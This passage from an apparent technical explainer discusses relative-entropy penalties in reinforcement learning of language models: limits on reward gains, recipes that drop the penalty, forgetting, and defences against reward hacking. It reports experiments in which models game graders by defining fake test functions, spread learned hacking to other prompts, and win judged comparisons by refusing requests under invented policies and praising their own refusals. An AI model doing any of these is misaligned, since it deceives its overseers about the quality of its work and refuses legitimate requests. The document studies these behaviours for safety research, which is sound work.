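The K part is the Donsker–Varadhan limit from earlier. The other part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest, so even a perfect learner can do no better than the best relevant answer among those 2M.

When p = 1, a dataset of 600 comparisons supports a budget of about 7.1 nats, and one of 300,000 supports 13.3. Five hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37%. A budget larger than the data supports can't help, and may let the model exploit errors in the proxy. The theory explains why the gain rises and reaches a limit, but not why it then falls, because the theory's ideal proxy is correct on average about whatever answer the model chooses.

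Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) fit the best gold reward with an R² of 0.992, but ln M fit almost as well (0.990). √(ln M) was clearly the better fit only for the larger proxies. The tests used best-of-n and reweighted samples from the reference, so they don't show that reinforcement learning reaches the same ceiling.

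### Why newer recipes drop the penalty

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Developers often train such models with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its standard loss includes a penalty for departing from the reference model, but developers can set the penalty's weight to zero.

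Lambert reports that most implementations of training from human feedback still used the penalty in 2026. Many recipes for training reasoning models with verifiable rewards dropped it to let the model learn more. Lambert argues that these rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, so the penalty is less necessary. One of his examples is a public GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 with β = 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the relative entropy rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy. The same group's training software now uses a fixed β of 0.05.

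Recipes for agents that use tools have moved further from the penalty. Lambert cites three from 2026:

- The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement".
- Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model.
- TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, which Lambert co-wrote, ended with β = 0. A small penalty had made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

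The TMax result is the most informative of these because it includes measurements of both a drawback and a benefit. Liu, Yu and colleagues also left out the penalty by default because it did not improve their results.

Long agent runs create a different kind of drift. The software that generates text may use slightly older weights than the software that trains the model, or calculate probabilities slightly differently, so the model learns from samples that do not match its current behaviour. In TMax, instability grew when runs had more than ten assistant turns and was absent in runs with fewer than five. Newer methods therefore leave out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling model and the training model.

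These methods limit each update, but small steps can still add up to a large distance from the original model, as they did for the walker with the slightly biased coin. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, relative entropy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly linearly. If every update adds 0.01 to d, each one moves the model 0.0001 nats from the previous version, but after 1,000 updates the model is 100 nats from the original.

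Another option is to keep the penalty and periodically replace the reference with the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that these resets led the model to regions where the reward model was more accurate. But if d, the square root of the relative entropy, adds up across resets, ten stages of one nat each can end 100 nats from the original model. A designer who relies on the penalty to keep rare behaviour rare would then lose most of that protection.

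### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can damage skills it already had. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on a fixed set of answers. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same performance on the new task, and that the loss of old skills closely tracked KL(π0||π), measured on prompts from the new task, with an R² of 0.96. Developers could so estimate forgetting without testing every old skill.

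The difference came from the source of the training answers. Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, which keeps it near its starting point even without an explicit penalty. Suppose a model solves a task in a quarter of its attempts. If training keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions, the relative entropy from the starting model is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the minimum for any policy that is always correct. If training makes the model always give a teacher's solution that it would originally have written once in a billion attempts, the relative entropy is 20.7 nats.

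Lambert also describes a visual navigation experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained models with absolute directions such as north and east, then tested them with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on this test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

These results support relative entropy as a measure of forgetting, but they don't show that an explicit penalty is the best way to prevent it. Forgetting tracked KL(π0||π), whereas the usual penalty is KL(π||π0). InstructGPT, an early model trained from human feedback, was also trained on ordinary text prediction during reinforcement learning to recover lost performance on public language tests.

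### Tests against reward hacking

In a controlled test on programming problems, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026, *The Persona Hierarchy Model*) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a grader it could exploit by defining its own test function, which reported success whatever the code did. They counted an answer as a hack if it used this trick and its solution was wrong.

They compared ordinary GRPO, GRPO with the usual penalty, and a version that rewards the model under a "programmer" prompt but penalises changes in its behaviour only under the default prompt. They also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for hacks so that the model is less likely to hack when not asked to. The table averages their results over four test prompts.

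| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 44.0% | 50% |
| GRPO with the usual penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with a penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.05% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 38% |

The usual penalty eliminated hacking but also most of the improvement in accuracy. The penalty under the default prompt eliminated almost all hacking and kept the improvement. The effect on hacking is far larger than the variation between runs, but the differences in accuracy are less certain, with standard deviations of up to 6.3 points.

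The model probably never tried the trick often enough to learn it, since hacking could still have raised its score after the penalty. Suppose the original model would use the trick once in a million answers and a passing answer earns one point. Hacking half the time then gives a relative entropy of 6.2 nats. At the penalty weight of 0.05 that Zhao and colleagues used, this subtracts 0.31 points per answer. If the hacks replace failed answers, they add 0.5 points per answer on average, for a net gain of 0.19. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own version of the penalty, which may give reinforcement learning fewer chances to sample a hack and reinforce it. A longer run, or a model that already knew the trick, might give a different result.

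When a hack and an honest solution earn the same reward, tilting the original model's distribution multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. If 5% of the original model's passing answers to a problem are hacks, then 5% of the passing answers under the penalised optimum are also hacks, whatever the value of β.

A relative-entropy penalty can make hacking worse than it would be without one. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced the share of hacks among accepted answers by about 0.10 from the original model's share. Raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 removed that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the original model's mix of hacks and honest answers is better than the mix that training would otherwise reach.

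A strong penalty also preserves other bad behaviour. With β = 10, if a harmful answer scores 5 points less than a good one, its odds relative to the good one fall only to 61% of their original value. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* notes that, near the optimum of the penalised objective, making bad answers rarer must reduce the average return.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* describes a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the model's weights have little effect on the objective, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. The paper reports better results than with a relative-entropy penalty in several settings, including training from human feedback and on mathematics problems scored by another model.

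### Misbehaviour that spreads

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) replicated earlier findings that a model that learns reward hacking during reinforcement learning can become more misaligned on unrelated tests. Inoculation prompting and training on environments without the loophole each reduced the effect.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a penalty can confine a behaviour that developers teach directly to the prompt used in training. They fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and penalised changes under the default prompt, this time using KL(π0||π). Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B hacked in 69.5% of tests under other prompts. The penalty reduced this to 10.7%, while hacking under the training prompt rose slightly, from 69.0% to 74.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty reduced the rate under other prompts from 87.1% to 24.5%.

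This is good evidence that relative entropy can limit the spread of a behaviour from one prompt to others. It is weaker evidence about unrelated kinds of misbehaviour, because the tests measured the same hacking that the models had learned. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares five defences against that broader problem, including a penalty for departing from a safe reference model. The best defence overall was mixing in ordinary training examples, chosen by how much the predictions of aligned and misaligned models differ on them.

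### Natural sentences and bad plans

Some people in online AI safety debates argue that the penalty keeps a model's sentences natural but does not restrain its plans, so the model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking.

Suppose the original model would adopt a harmful plan in one answer out of a thousand. By the chain rule, a trained model that always adopts the plan, but otherwise writes as the original would after adopting it, has a relative entropy of 6.9 nats, however long the answer is. Writing 200 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the original model, takes about 1,380 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.35 points of reward for the plan and 69 for the gibberish, although the plan may do far more harm.

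The silent teacher in the Mixtral experiment fits this account, since most of its relative entropy came from the first few empty turns. Liu, Yu and colleagues found a more elaborate strategy when they trained models against judges that reason before scoring. The model refused the request, invented a policy that prohibited it, and praised its own refusal. With this strategy, a Llama-3.1-8B model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, as judged by GPT-4.1. But that model was trained without a relative-entropy penalty, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty would have allowed this strategy.

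Zhao and colleagues' results count against the strongest form of the argument. Defining a fake test function is a plan that can be carried out in ordinary-looking code, yet it almost never appeared in the runs with a penalty. The penalty does restrain plans, but it depends on how improbable they are under the reference model, regardless of their consequences. Developers could measure the shift in plans directly by labelling the plan in each answer and using the chain rule to separate the relative entropy of the plans from that of the wording. This would reveal a model whose plans had moved by several nats, even if its average relative entropy per token looked normal.
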